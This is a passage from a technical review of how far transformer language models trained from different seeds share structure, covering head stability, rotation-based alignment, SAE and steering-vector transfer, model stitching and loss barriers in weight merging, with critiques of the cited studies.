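which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 words, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. But the scores of unrelated heads would fall as well, so the decline does not show that heads correspond less well on long texts.

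Cosine similarity also overstates how alike two heads are when both attend mostly to the first token. If each head gives that token 80 per cent of its attention and gives the remaining 20 per cent to a single other token, different for each head, the cosine similarity of their attention patterns is still about 0.94.

The baseline probably also varies between layers. When Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single model, those in the early and late layers were the most similar to their neighbours, and those in the middle layers were the most distinct. Stability is also higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. If all the heads in a layer do much the same thing, each will closely match some head in another copy of the model, whether or not it has a counterpart of its own there. A score of 0.70 among very different heads could therefore be stronger evidence of correspondence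 than a score near 1 among similar ones.

A useful check would be whether a head resembles its best match in another copy of the network more than it resembles its closest neighbour in its own layer. Bali and colleagues report only the average similarity to neighbours, which is not comparable with the similarity to a best match. Their method can also match several heads to the same head in the other copy, so a high average similarity between matched heads does not imply that every head has its own counterpart.

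The gap between the most and least stable layers was somewhat larger in models with 8 heads per layer than in those with 16. This may be because searching through more heads turns up closer matches by chance.

Finally, the measure ignores what heads copy, so even a perfect stability score would not establish that two heads do the same job. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to identify the training examples that promote induction heads. A score based only on attention patterns worked less well than one that also accounted for the value and output matrices.

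### Weight norms, AdamW and the importance of unstable heads

Bali and colleagues looked for properties of layers that correlate with stability and found that layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. A two-layer model gives only two data points, so its correlation has to be 1 or −1. The size of the query matrix depends on the choice of basis, so the size of the query-key map would be a better measure.

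Because of this correlation, the researchers tried AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, and barely changed prediction error. Stability rose only slightly in the shallower models with MLPs.

One explanation is that weight decay makes different runs converge on more similar heads. Another is that it raises the similarity expected by chance. Weight decay favours small query-key maps, which produce smaller differences between attention scores and so flatter attention patterns. Two nearly flat patterns have a cosine similarity close to 1 whatever the heads do. Comparing the similarity of neighbouring heads under the two optimizers would help to distinguish these explanations.

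Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to be negative in deeper layers, so they conclude that unstable heads matter more there. This is weak evidence, because with eight heads in a layer, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of 0.38.

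Redundancy could also produce a negative correlation. A head with near-duplicates in its own layer is likely to have a match elsewhere, and removing it does little harm because the duplicates remain. Xu's experiments show that single removals can mislead. Four heads in one small model together supported a retrieval task. Removing all four lowered accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, but the most damaging single removal lowered it only to about 60 per cent.

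Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine between attention patterns, so the scores are not directly comparable. CKA can be close to 1 when two networks share one high-variance direction and little else. It also compares the whole stream at once, whereas the cosine compares one head at a time. The stream may well be more stable, but to show this, they would need to apply the same measure to the stream and to the combined output of the heads, or compare each score with its own chance baseline.

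### Whether matches sit in the same layer

When Bali and colleagues allowed matches between heads in different layers, scores rose only slightly, and a head's best match was usually in the same layer or one close to it. Middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

Small Pythia models show the same pattern. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how the 14-million-parameter model distinguishes the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main copy, when the model processed the noun, one head in layer 3 put 76 per cent of its attention on the adjective before it. They repeated the analysis on nine other seeds. Attention to the adjective always rose most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. These are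 the middle layers of the six-layer model.

Trott found a similar split in the same nine seeds for heads that attend to the previous token. This may not be independent evidence, because the adjective in the test sentences comes just before the noun. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the main copy attended mainly to "of", while another head in layer 3 still attended to the adjective. The strongest head is therefore closer to a previous-token head than to one that specialises in word meanings.

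Trott also examined three larger Pythia sizes. In all four sizes, attention to the previous token rose at around step 1,000, and in larger models it rose somewhat earlier and reached a higher peak. The layers in which these heads formed were much less consistent. Swapping two layers does not in general preserve a network's function, so trained networks that form these heads in different layers do differ, even if the difference has little effect on the output.

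Xu found larger differences in which layers the heads occupied. An 8-layer model, trained from six different seeds, learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. With one seed, the heads that Xu identified were all in the first layer, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers barely affected recall. With the other five, the identified heads were in the last three layers.

Xu tested whether two seeds use the same four first-layer heads by removing the heads with the same numbers from the second seed. Accuracy fell from 53 to 25 per cent, and Xu concludes that both seeds use these heads. But head numbers are arbitrary, and four heads chosen at random from 16 would have the same four numbers only once in 1,820 times. It seems more likely that the second seed depends on its first layer in general, and that removing any four heads there would do similar damage. Xu doesn't report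 removing other heads as a control, and a chart in the same paper indicates that removing another seed's heads has no effect.

Architecture may also influence where a type of head appears. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model that computes all the keys and values in a layer from one compressed vector. All five of its induction heads were in layer 12. The paper suggests that sharing this vector makes it efficient to keep the heads in one layer, but it studied only one trained model, so their position could also be due to the random seed.

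### What follows from heads being discrete

The clearest prediction from symmetry is that a head's number carries no information across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists the heads with known roles in four seeds of a two-layer model that has no MLPs and 8 heads per layer, numbered 0 to 7.

| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
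|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 5 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 6 | 1, 3 |

Some heads have the same number and the same role in more than one seed. For example, head 6 is an induction head in seeds 1 and 3. There are four such matches across the six pairs of seeds, which is also the number expected if the numbering were random.

Because heads are discrete, researchers can also look for a counterpart by checking heads one by one, without considering every possible mixture of them. In this model the search finds counterparts for all three types of head. But seeds 1 and 4 have two induction heads while seeds 2 and 3 have one, so a one-to-one match between seeds 1 and 2 would leave one induction head unmatched. The function symmetries do not determine how many heads share a role, and the role can also shift between heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes an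 intervention on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that weakened some induction heads while others grew stronger.

Wang and colleagues also compared the four seeds as whole networks. For each of many tokens in context, they computed one susceptibility per head, 16 in all. A susceptibility measures how closely changes in the prediction of that token go with changes in the overall loss when one perturbs the head's weights. They mapped the tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities sit close together. The maps of all four seeds look alike, with word endings along one side of a long body and tokens predictable by induction along the other. All four also develop a "fin" of spaces that follow other spaces, although it forms differently in different seeds.

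Renumbering the heads does not change the distances between these lists, so one can compare the maps without matching heads. But rotating the 16-dimensional space would not change the distances either, so the maps could look the same even if two seeds divided the work among their heads quite differently. Wang and colleagues also judged the likeness by eye. The second-largest direction of variation in the susceptibilities gives more direct evidence about the heads. In all four seeds, it separates the heads of the induction circuit from the others in their layer, even though the circuit has five heads in two seeds and three in the other two.

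## Subspaces: the same content in rotated coordinates

Unlike an attention head, a direction in one copy's residual stream could correspond to any direction in another's, so two streams are easier to compare as wholes, or through subspaces, than axis by axis.

### Comparing clouds of activations

Running a network on $m$ texts and recording the stream at one layer gives $m$ points in a space of $d$ dimensions. Rotating the stream leaves the dot products between these points unchanged. Conversely, if $X$ and $Y$ are the activation matrices of two networks of equal width, with one row per text, and $XX^\top = YY^\top$, then $Y = XR$ for some rotation or reflection $R$. The dot products therefore determine everything about the points except their orientation.

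A subspace consists of all the weighted sums of a few directions. Suppose one copy represents text position and sentence length along two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, while a second copy, after alignment, uses $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt2$. Neither of these directions has a cosine above 0.71 with $u$ or $v$, yet both pairs span the same plane, and a linear probe can read both quantities from either copy.

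The two copies have to be aligned before their planes are compared, because two unrelated planes in a 512-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Without alignment, the comparison would show no similarity even if the planes' contents were identical.

### When equal predictions force a linear relation

There is a theorem that guarantees such a match at the end of the network. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that compute probabilities as

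$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far, $f(x)$ is the vector that the final matrix multiplies, and $g(y)$ is the row of that matrix for token $y$. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form.

Suppose a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ of the same dimension $d$, assigns the same probabilities to every token after every text. Taking the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

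$$\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x) = \big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x).$$

Now choose $d$ pairs of tokens and make their difference vectors the columns of two matrices, $L'$ and $L$. The $d$ equations become $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$, so

$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every text. The proof assumes that $L$ and $L'$ are invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This condition requires at least $d+1$ tokens, and language models have tens of thousands.

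The theorem allows any invertible $A$, but RMSNorm narrows this to rotations. With the gains folded into the final matrix, every $f(x)$ and every $f'(x)$ has length $\sqrt d$. So $A$ must preserve the length of every vector that occurs, which means

$$f(x)^\top\left(A^\top A - I\right)f(x) = 0.$$

Each text gives one linear equation for the $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries of the symmetric matrix in the middle. With enough varied texts, all the entries must be zero, so $A$ is a rotation or reflection.

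None of this applies to earlier layers. Two models could reach the same final vectors by different computations, and proving a theorem for intermediate layers is still an open problem.

### Nearly equal predictions

Trained copies never make exactly the same predictions, and even small differences can weaken the guarantee more than one might expect. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of two models' probabilities, weighting each token by its probability under the first model. Suppose one model gives an implausible next word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. This hardly affects the KL divergence, but the log-ratio is about 7, and the proof above recovers $f(x)$ from such log-ratios.

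Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, turned this into a proof that models with an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them can have representations that are far from linearly related. They permute the vectors $g(y)$ among the labels and move each $f(x)$ so that it keeps its angle to the vector of its most likely label. This changes which labels are neighbours, but lengthening the vectors $g(y)$ concentrates the probability on the top label, so the neighbours matter less. In a numerical example, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the two representations stayed near 0.001.

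They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final representations. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another it lay between those for cars and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two classifiers was above 1, so their predictions were not nearly equal, and the result shows only that equal accuracy does not guarantee similar representations. Such rearrangements are probably easier in two dimensions, where a cluster on a circle has only two neighbours. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

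A stricter measure of difference does give a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues use the root-mean-square difference between the models' logits, after subtracting the mean logit for each text. If this distance is $\delta$, the average canonical correlation is at least

$$1 - \frac{\delta^2}{d\,\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their $d$ directions of variation. The bound is therefore weak if some directions hardly vary.

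The KL divergence also bounds $\delta^2$ if no probability falls below some $\tau$, but only up to a factor of $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000 and the factor is at least 23 million, so the bound is useless in practice. The difference showed up in student networks trained to imitate a teacher that classified pictures of birds. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher. But a linear probe on their final vectors identified attributes such as crest colour barely better than chance, whereas students trained to match the logits kept much of this information.

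Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which controls the KL divergence but not the logit distance. For small Pythia models, even the KL divergence between seeds stays substantial. Fehlauer and colleagues found that on rare tokens, the copies differ more at the end of training than at the start. So the theory makes a linear relation between copies plausible, but whether and how closely it holds is an empirical question.

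### An SAE moved between copies

McCann tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70M, whose stream has 512 dimensions, and on a two-layer model with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional stream. The small model reads strings of three kinds of brackets and tracks how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the string is valid. In the main experiment, five copies of the small model shared frozen input and output matrices.

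The test was to train a sparse autoencoder on one copy's stream and apply it to another's. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction $\hat x$ of each activation $x$ and 0 for always guessing the mean $\bar x$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

McCann then used Procrustes alignment to fit one rotation between the two copies, applied it to the second copy's activations and ran the same SAE again. The table also shows how well each SAE feature's activity correlates between the two copies on the same text.

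| Measurement | Bracket model | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Bracket models trained without any shared matrices gave similar reconstruction scores, between 0.97 and 0.99 after rotation. McCann concludes that trained copies compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The evidence for the random rotation is much better than the evidence that the copies compute the same function.

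### How random the rotation is

The fitted rotations between Pythia copies have an average distance of 31.99 from the identity, compared with 32.00 expected for random rotations. Any rotation whose diagonal entries sum to about zero is about this far from the identity, including most reorderings of the axes.

McCann's second test compares the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations, which lie on a circle in the complex plane, with those of random rotations. The two distributions are almost identical. But the eigenvalues of a random reordering of 512 coordinates are also spread almost evenly around the circle, so this test would hardly distinguish a random reordering from a random rotation.

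The distance to the nearest reordering is more informative. It averaged 29.6. It would be 0 if the copies differed only in the order of their axes, and about 22.6 if half the axes had also changed sign, so the axes are mixed. But a few exceptions could easily go unnoticed. If five outlier axes corresponded exactly and a random rotation related the other 507 dimensions, the distance would change by less than 1 per cent. So the result leaves open whether the few axes that Adam makes special recur.

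A random-looking rotation doesn't show that the copies have the same content either. Procrustes alignment always returns a rotation, and for two unrelated clouds of random points it would return a random one.

Coordinates are much more stable within one training run. In one Pythia copy, the rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 was at a distance of 16.8 from the identity, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of 0.72. Most coordinates late in training therefore still resemble the same coordinates early on. But moving the SAE between these checkpoints without a rotation gave an explained variance of −0.86, and a rotation raised it to 0.73.

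### How much content the rotation matches

The case for shared content rests mainly on explained variance, which can be high even when the content differs. On the bracket model, McCann gave the SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it explained 0.94 to 0.98 of their variance. An SAE can evidently reconstruct almost anything that varies in the right directions by the right amounts. A rotation that aligned the main directions of variation could therefore score nearly as well as the fitted one, even if matching activations in the copies came from different texts. McCann does not report a Gaussian baseline for Pythia.

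A few directions with very large variance would have a similar effect. If one direction carried 90 per cent of the variance, getting that direction right would be enough to score 0.9. Outlier coordinates and unusually long first-token vectors make this a real possibility in language models, and McCann does not report removing them.

McCann also does not report testing the rotation on held-out text, though this is probably a smaller problem. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 degrees of freedom, while the 65,536 tokens in the Pythia experiment provide over 33 million numbers, so overfitting should be slight if the fit used all of them.

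Even after rotation, a feature's activity on one Pythia copy predicts on average only 6 to 19 per cent of the variance in its activity on another, which suggests that much of the finer content does not match. Part of the shortfall may come from the SAE, whose features switch on only above a threshold, so small errors in the input can turn them on or off. Adding errors of the same size to the first copy's activations would show how much of the shortfall comes from this effect.

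Another of McCann's results raises doubts about the SAEs. For each feature direction in one copy's SAE, the most similar direction in another copy's SAE had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, with no rotation applied. If the features were the same up to a random rotation, these cosines should be near chance, about 0.18 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. McCann's explanation is that the SAEs' decoders line up between copies while their encoders do not. But the encoder and decoder work in the same stream, so a rotation should affect both.

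A shared starting point would explain the cosines more simply. If all the SAEs began with the same random directions and training moved them only slightly, their directions would match regardless of what the models had learned. The SAEs could still reconstruct well, because 4,096 random directions are more than enough to span 512 dimensions. This is a guess, since McCann does not say how the SAEs were initialised, but repeating the experiment with different SAE seeds would test it. If it is right, the low correlations of feature activity are also weak evidence about meaningful features.

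McCann tested the bracket model without using SAEs, by replacing the output of each of its ten components (eight heads and two MLPs) with its average and measuring the increase in the loss. Rotating the coordinates does not change this increase, so copies that differed only by a rotation would show identical increases once their heads were matched. The increases in the first copy had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in the other copies. These correlations are imprecise because there are only ten components, and matching the heads wrongly could have lowered them. Still, they suggest that the copies divide the computation differently among their components, even with shared input and output matrices.

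Uncorrected steering vectors did not transfer between copies. McCann built three in one Pythia copy, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them to other copies. They changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but KL divergence, the measure used, gives the size of a change and not its direction, so the vectors may simply have been disruptive. The obvious next step is to rotate the vectors before adding them, but McCann reports no results for that.

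### Stitching two models together

Model stitching is a more demanding test of shared content. It runs the first layers of model A, converts their output with a simple map, and feeds the result to the later layers of model B. The loss then depends on everything that B's later layers use, including directions with little variance.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of models from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fitted the map, a matrix plus a constant vector, to reproduce B's activations from A's. They did not train it on next-token prediction, so it could not learn to predict tokens by itself. The table shows the loss on web text. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

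| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The first half of GPT-2 small followed by the second half of GPT-2 medium predicts almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone. For the Pythia models, both combinations predict worse than either model alone. A linear map therefore carries over most, but not all, of what the later layers need.

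How well a feature transfers depends on what kind of feature it is. Chen and colleagues sorted the features of a GPT-2 SAE by whether they stayed active when a language model rewrote a sentence to keep its structure but change its meaning. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Two features that adjust how certain the model is, like the neuron in GPT-2's last layer described earlier, kept the properties typical of that role. Similarly, steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language worked almost fully for some languages and barely for others, with better results for more common languages.

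These models differ in size as well as seed. If a new seed alone is a smaller change, as Gurnee and colleagues assume, two models that differ only in seed should map onto each other at least as well. However, Chen and colleagues allowed any linear map, so their results do not show that a rotation would be enough.

### A rotation compared with the best linear map

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, measured how much is lost by restricting the map to a rotation. They used 17 language models from five families, with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each word, they computed the direction in the stream that most raises a model's tendency to produce it, as in the work on the J-space. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to move the vectors of 300 other words. (Where the models' widths differ, the map also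 discards some dimensions.)

To judge a moved vector, they added it to the receiving model's stream and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. Pushing a model towards "dog", for example, should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They compared these side effects with those of the receiving model's own vector for the same word.

| Map between the models | Correlation at mid-depth | Correlation in late layers |
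|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, with variances adjusted before and after | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted to shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation thus achieves 92 per cent of the best linear map's score. Most of the remaining gap closes once the map also adjusts how strongly each model varies along its main directions. This experiment avoids the main weaknesses of McCann's, because it tests the rotation on new words, includes a shuffled control and measures an effect on behaviour. Removing the ten largest outlier directions lowered the scores only slightly, so those directions do not account for the match.

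Some of the agreement comes from the vocabulary. Words with similar uses have similar rows in every model's final matrix, and a linear map fitted to those rows alone reached 0.68 at both depths. The intermediate layers therefore add relatively little to the agreement late in the network, but much more early on.

A rotation can also score nearly as well as the best linear map without carrying over most of the content. Murphy and Brostow moved vectors between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. The rotation achieved about 85 per cent of the best linear map's effect, but only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. Even between two language models, the side effects of giving each model its own vector for a word correlated at only about 0.45.

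Normalisation helps explain why a rotation does so well, since it fixes the angles within each model's stream, but it does not make the angles agree between models. Murphy and Brostow suggest, but do not test, that the angles agree because the models learn the same relationships between concepts from the same world. If the dot products among one model's vectors match those among the other model's corresponding vectors, the two sets differ only by a rotation.

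### Reading and steering after transfer

A linear map between two models, A and B, transforms probes and steering vectors differently unless it is a rotation, just as a change of coordinates within one model does. If $h \mapsto Mh + b$ converts A's activations to B's, a steering vector $v$ from A becomes $Mv$ in B. If $h \mapsto M'h + b'$ converts B's activations to A's, a probe $w$ from A becomes $M'^\top w$ in B.

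The constant $b$ should not affect a steering vector, since it cancels in the difference between two activations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) nevertheless adds $b$ when moving steering vectors from small models to large ones, which shifts every vector by the same amount regardless of the behaviour the vector is meant to produce.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) applied the two rules to versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on neutral text, then used them to move directions for truthfulness and sentiment between models. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive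 by thresholds set in advance.

The difference may arise because a probe needs only a direction that correlates with the property, while a steering vector has to push along directions that later layers use. Within each model, too, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that best changed it. A probe that transfers between two models is therefore weak evidence that they use the information in the same way.

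## Aligning and averaging weights as a test of shared structure

The comparisons so far used activations, usually from one layer at a time. Researchers can also compare two networks' weights. They align one network with the other using a function symmetry, average their weights and check whether the averaged network still works.

### The loss barrier

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two trained networks, $g$ a function symmetry and $L$ the loss on test data. The straight line between $\theta_A$ and the aligned network $g\theta_B$ consists of the weights $\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,g\theta_B$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along this line:

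$$B = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,g\theta_B\big) - \lambda L(\theta_A) - (1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

Some papers subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses instead, which makes little difference if the networks are about equally good. In a language model, a barrier of 0.7 means perplexity roughly doubles at the worst point. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

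A small example shows why alignment matters. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ with two neurons, and a second copy has the same neurons in the opposite order. If we average their weights directly, both neurons have input weights $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and an output weight of 0, so the output is always zero. If we swap the second copy's neurons before averaging, the average is identical to the original.

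Attention heads have the same problem with continuous symmetries. In *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider two heads that are identical except that one has its query matrix multiplied by $c$ and its key matrix divided by $c$. Averaging the matrices multiplies the query-key map by $(1+c)(1+1/c)/4$, which is 1.56 for $c = 4$. For $c = -1$ the factor is zero, so the averaged head attends equally to every token.

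If two networks differ only by a symmetry, undoing it reduces the barrier to zero. A barrier that is high before alignment and low afterwards therefore suggests that the symmetry accounts for most of the difference between the two networks.

### Permutations in image classifiers

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutations are enough. In the version given by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, most networks found by SGD can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has about $10^{3498}$ orderings, so nobody can try them all. Ainsworth and colleagues compared three ways to find a good one:

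- Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs.
- Weight matching reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable in general, so the method improves one layer at a time.
- Learned matching searches for the ordering that minimises the loss of the averaged network.

"Git Re-Basin" reported the first zero-barrier linear path between ResNets, a common type of image classifier, trained independently on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. A barrier remained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset.

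Matching worked poorly on simple networks early in training and improved as training went on, so reordering can't connect every pair of networks. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two solutions that no reordering connects, though these are unlike the solutions SGD finds. They conclude that connectivity is a property of the training procedure rather than the architecture.

### Transformers need rotations

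Reordering neurons leaves most of a transformer's symmetries unused. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, also rotated each head's query, key, value and output matrices towards those of the other model, using an exact formula for the best rotation. In two vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, rotation brought the weights closer together than reordering did. But the simple average of the weights classified only 10.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 7.6 per cent without alignment and 10 per cent for guessing. Their method does not align the residual streams, which may explain why it helped so little. They also merged language models, but these had been fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint, so the results provide little evidence about models trained from different seeds.

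*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* adds a rotation of the whole residual stream. The researchers trained six-layer vision transformers from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two six-layer GPT-2-style models on a collection of books. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
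| Weight matching, stream rotated | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Allowing rotations of the residual stream instead of only permutations removed the barrier between the vision transformers and cut the barrier between the language models by about three quarters. The language models' remaining barrier of 0.41 corresponds to a perplexity about 50 per cent higher at the worst point on the path between them.

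Weight matching gives a cleaner comparison because it never uses the loss. Repeated rounds of matching brought no significant improvement when they could only reorder the stream's coordinates, but the barrier fell steadily for about five rounds when they could also rotate them. This supports the conclusion from activations that the streams of different seeds differ by a rotation that mixes the axes.

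Inside the heads, too, most of the benefit comes from rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues took trained six-layer transformers, re-initialised the first attention layer with different seeds and retrained only that layer. Reordering the heads left 62 to 91 per cent of the original loss barrier. Reordering them and rotating the coordinates inside each head left 10 to 16 per cent, and using all the invertible changes that the architecture allows left 7 to 11 per cent. That last gain is small, which makes sense if weight decay keeps paired matrices balanced, since only rotations preserve that balance.

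In these experiments the rest of the network stayed frozen, so the two versions shared the same residual stream coordinates. When Tran, Bui and colleagues re-initialised the whole transformer, they found connectivity only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or three larger text datasets, even after trying many head orderings and seeds. They suggest that larger datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex. Another possible reason is that the alignment method they describe does not rotate the residual stream.

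### Models with billions of parameters

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* applies learned matching to public models. The method starts from weight matching, keeps the pairing of neurons and heads fixed, and learns the rotations and other continuous changes by minimising the loss along the line between the two models' weights. The main version learns a change of coordinates for both models instead of only one. The table shows barriers on ImageNet for the vision transformer ViT-L and on Wikipedia text for the language models. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

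| Model pair | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned for one model | Learned for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | – | 0.18 |
| Llama-style 1.8B | 7.50 | – | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

The barriers in the last column are low, but most of these pairs do not test the effect of the seed alone. One model in each Pythia pair trained on the original dataset and the other on a deduplicated version, and the paper does not report whether their starting weights differed. The 1.8B models trained on two different datasets.

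In an ablation on ViT-Base, general invertible maps again added little beyond rotations. Restricting the changes inside heads to rotations raised the barrier from 0.82 to 0.88, while allowing no changes inside heads raised it to 1.48.

### Alignments fitted to the barrier

Learned matching minimises nearly the same quantity that the test then measures. Applying a symmetry does not change what the two endpoint models compute, but it can change what every model between them computes. In Pythia-1B, the choice of coordinates for the value vectors alone provides more than 8 million free parameters. The matching procedure could therefore be training the averaged model as well as finding a match that already existed.

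For the small vision transformers, there is good evidence that most of the alignment came from the weights themselves. When learned matching started from weight matching, it reduced the barrier to zero within one or two passes through the data, while hardly changing the pairing of neurons and heads and adjusting the rotation only slightly. When it started with no alignment, a barrier remained after 15 passes. The researchers measured the barriers on test images.

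For the large models, by contrast, weight matching barely lowered the barriers and sometimes raised them. Nearly all the improvement came from training on about 400 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and the alignment appears to have adapted the models to that text. The two Pythia-1B models have perplexities of 17.7 and 17.6, but the interpolated models one tenth of the way from each end reach 13.0 and 13.1. An improvement of a quarter looks more like adaptation to Wikipedia than the gain that often comes from averaging models. The midpoint has a perplexity of 22.3, so the barrier is about 0.23 when measured against the endpoints, but would be about 0.53 when measured against the two better models near them.

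Merging also lowers accuracy considerably on other tasks. On a set of science questions, accuracy falls from 83.9 per cent for the original Pythia-1B to 64.4 per cent for the merged model. On a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, it falls from 71.0 to 56.4 per cent, not far above chance. The merged models still do better than unaligned averages, which score 35.5 per cent on the science questions and 54.4 per cent on the physical reasoning test.

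A third network provides a further check. If B and C each align with A because all three have the same structure, the aligned versions of B and C should also connect to each other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* cites earlier work by Ito and colleagues, who argue that permutations from weight matching pass this check more often than learned permutations, which may overfit to one pair of networks. Another useful control would be to run learned matching on two models trained for unrelated tasks, since shared structure could not explain a low barrier there.

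### Wide networks can connect without matching

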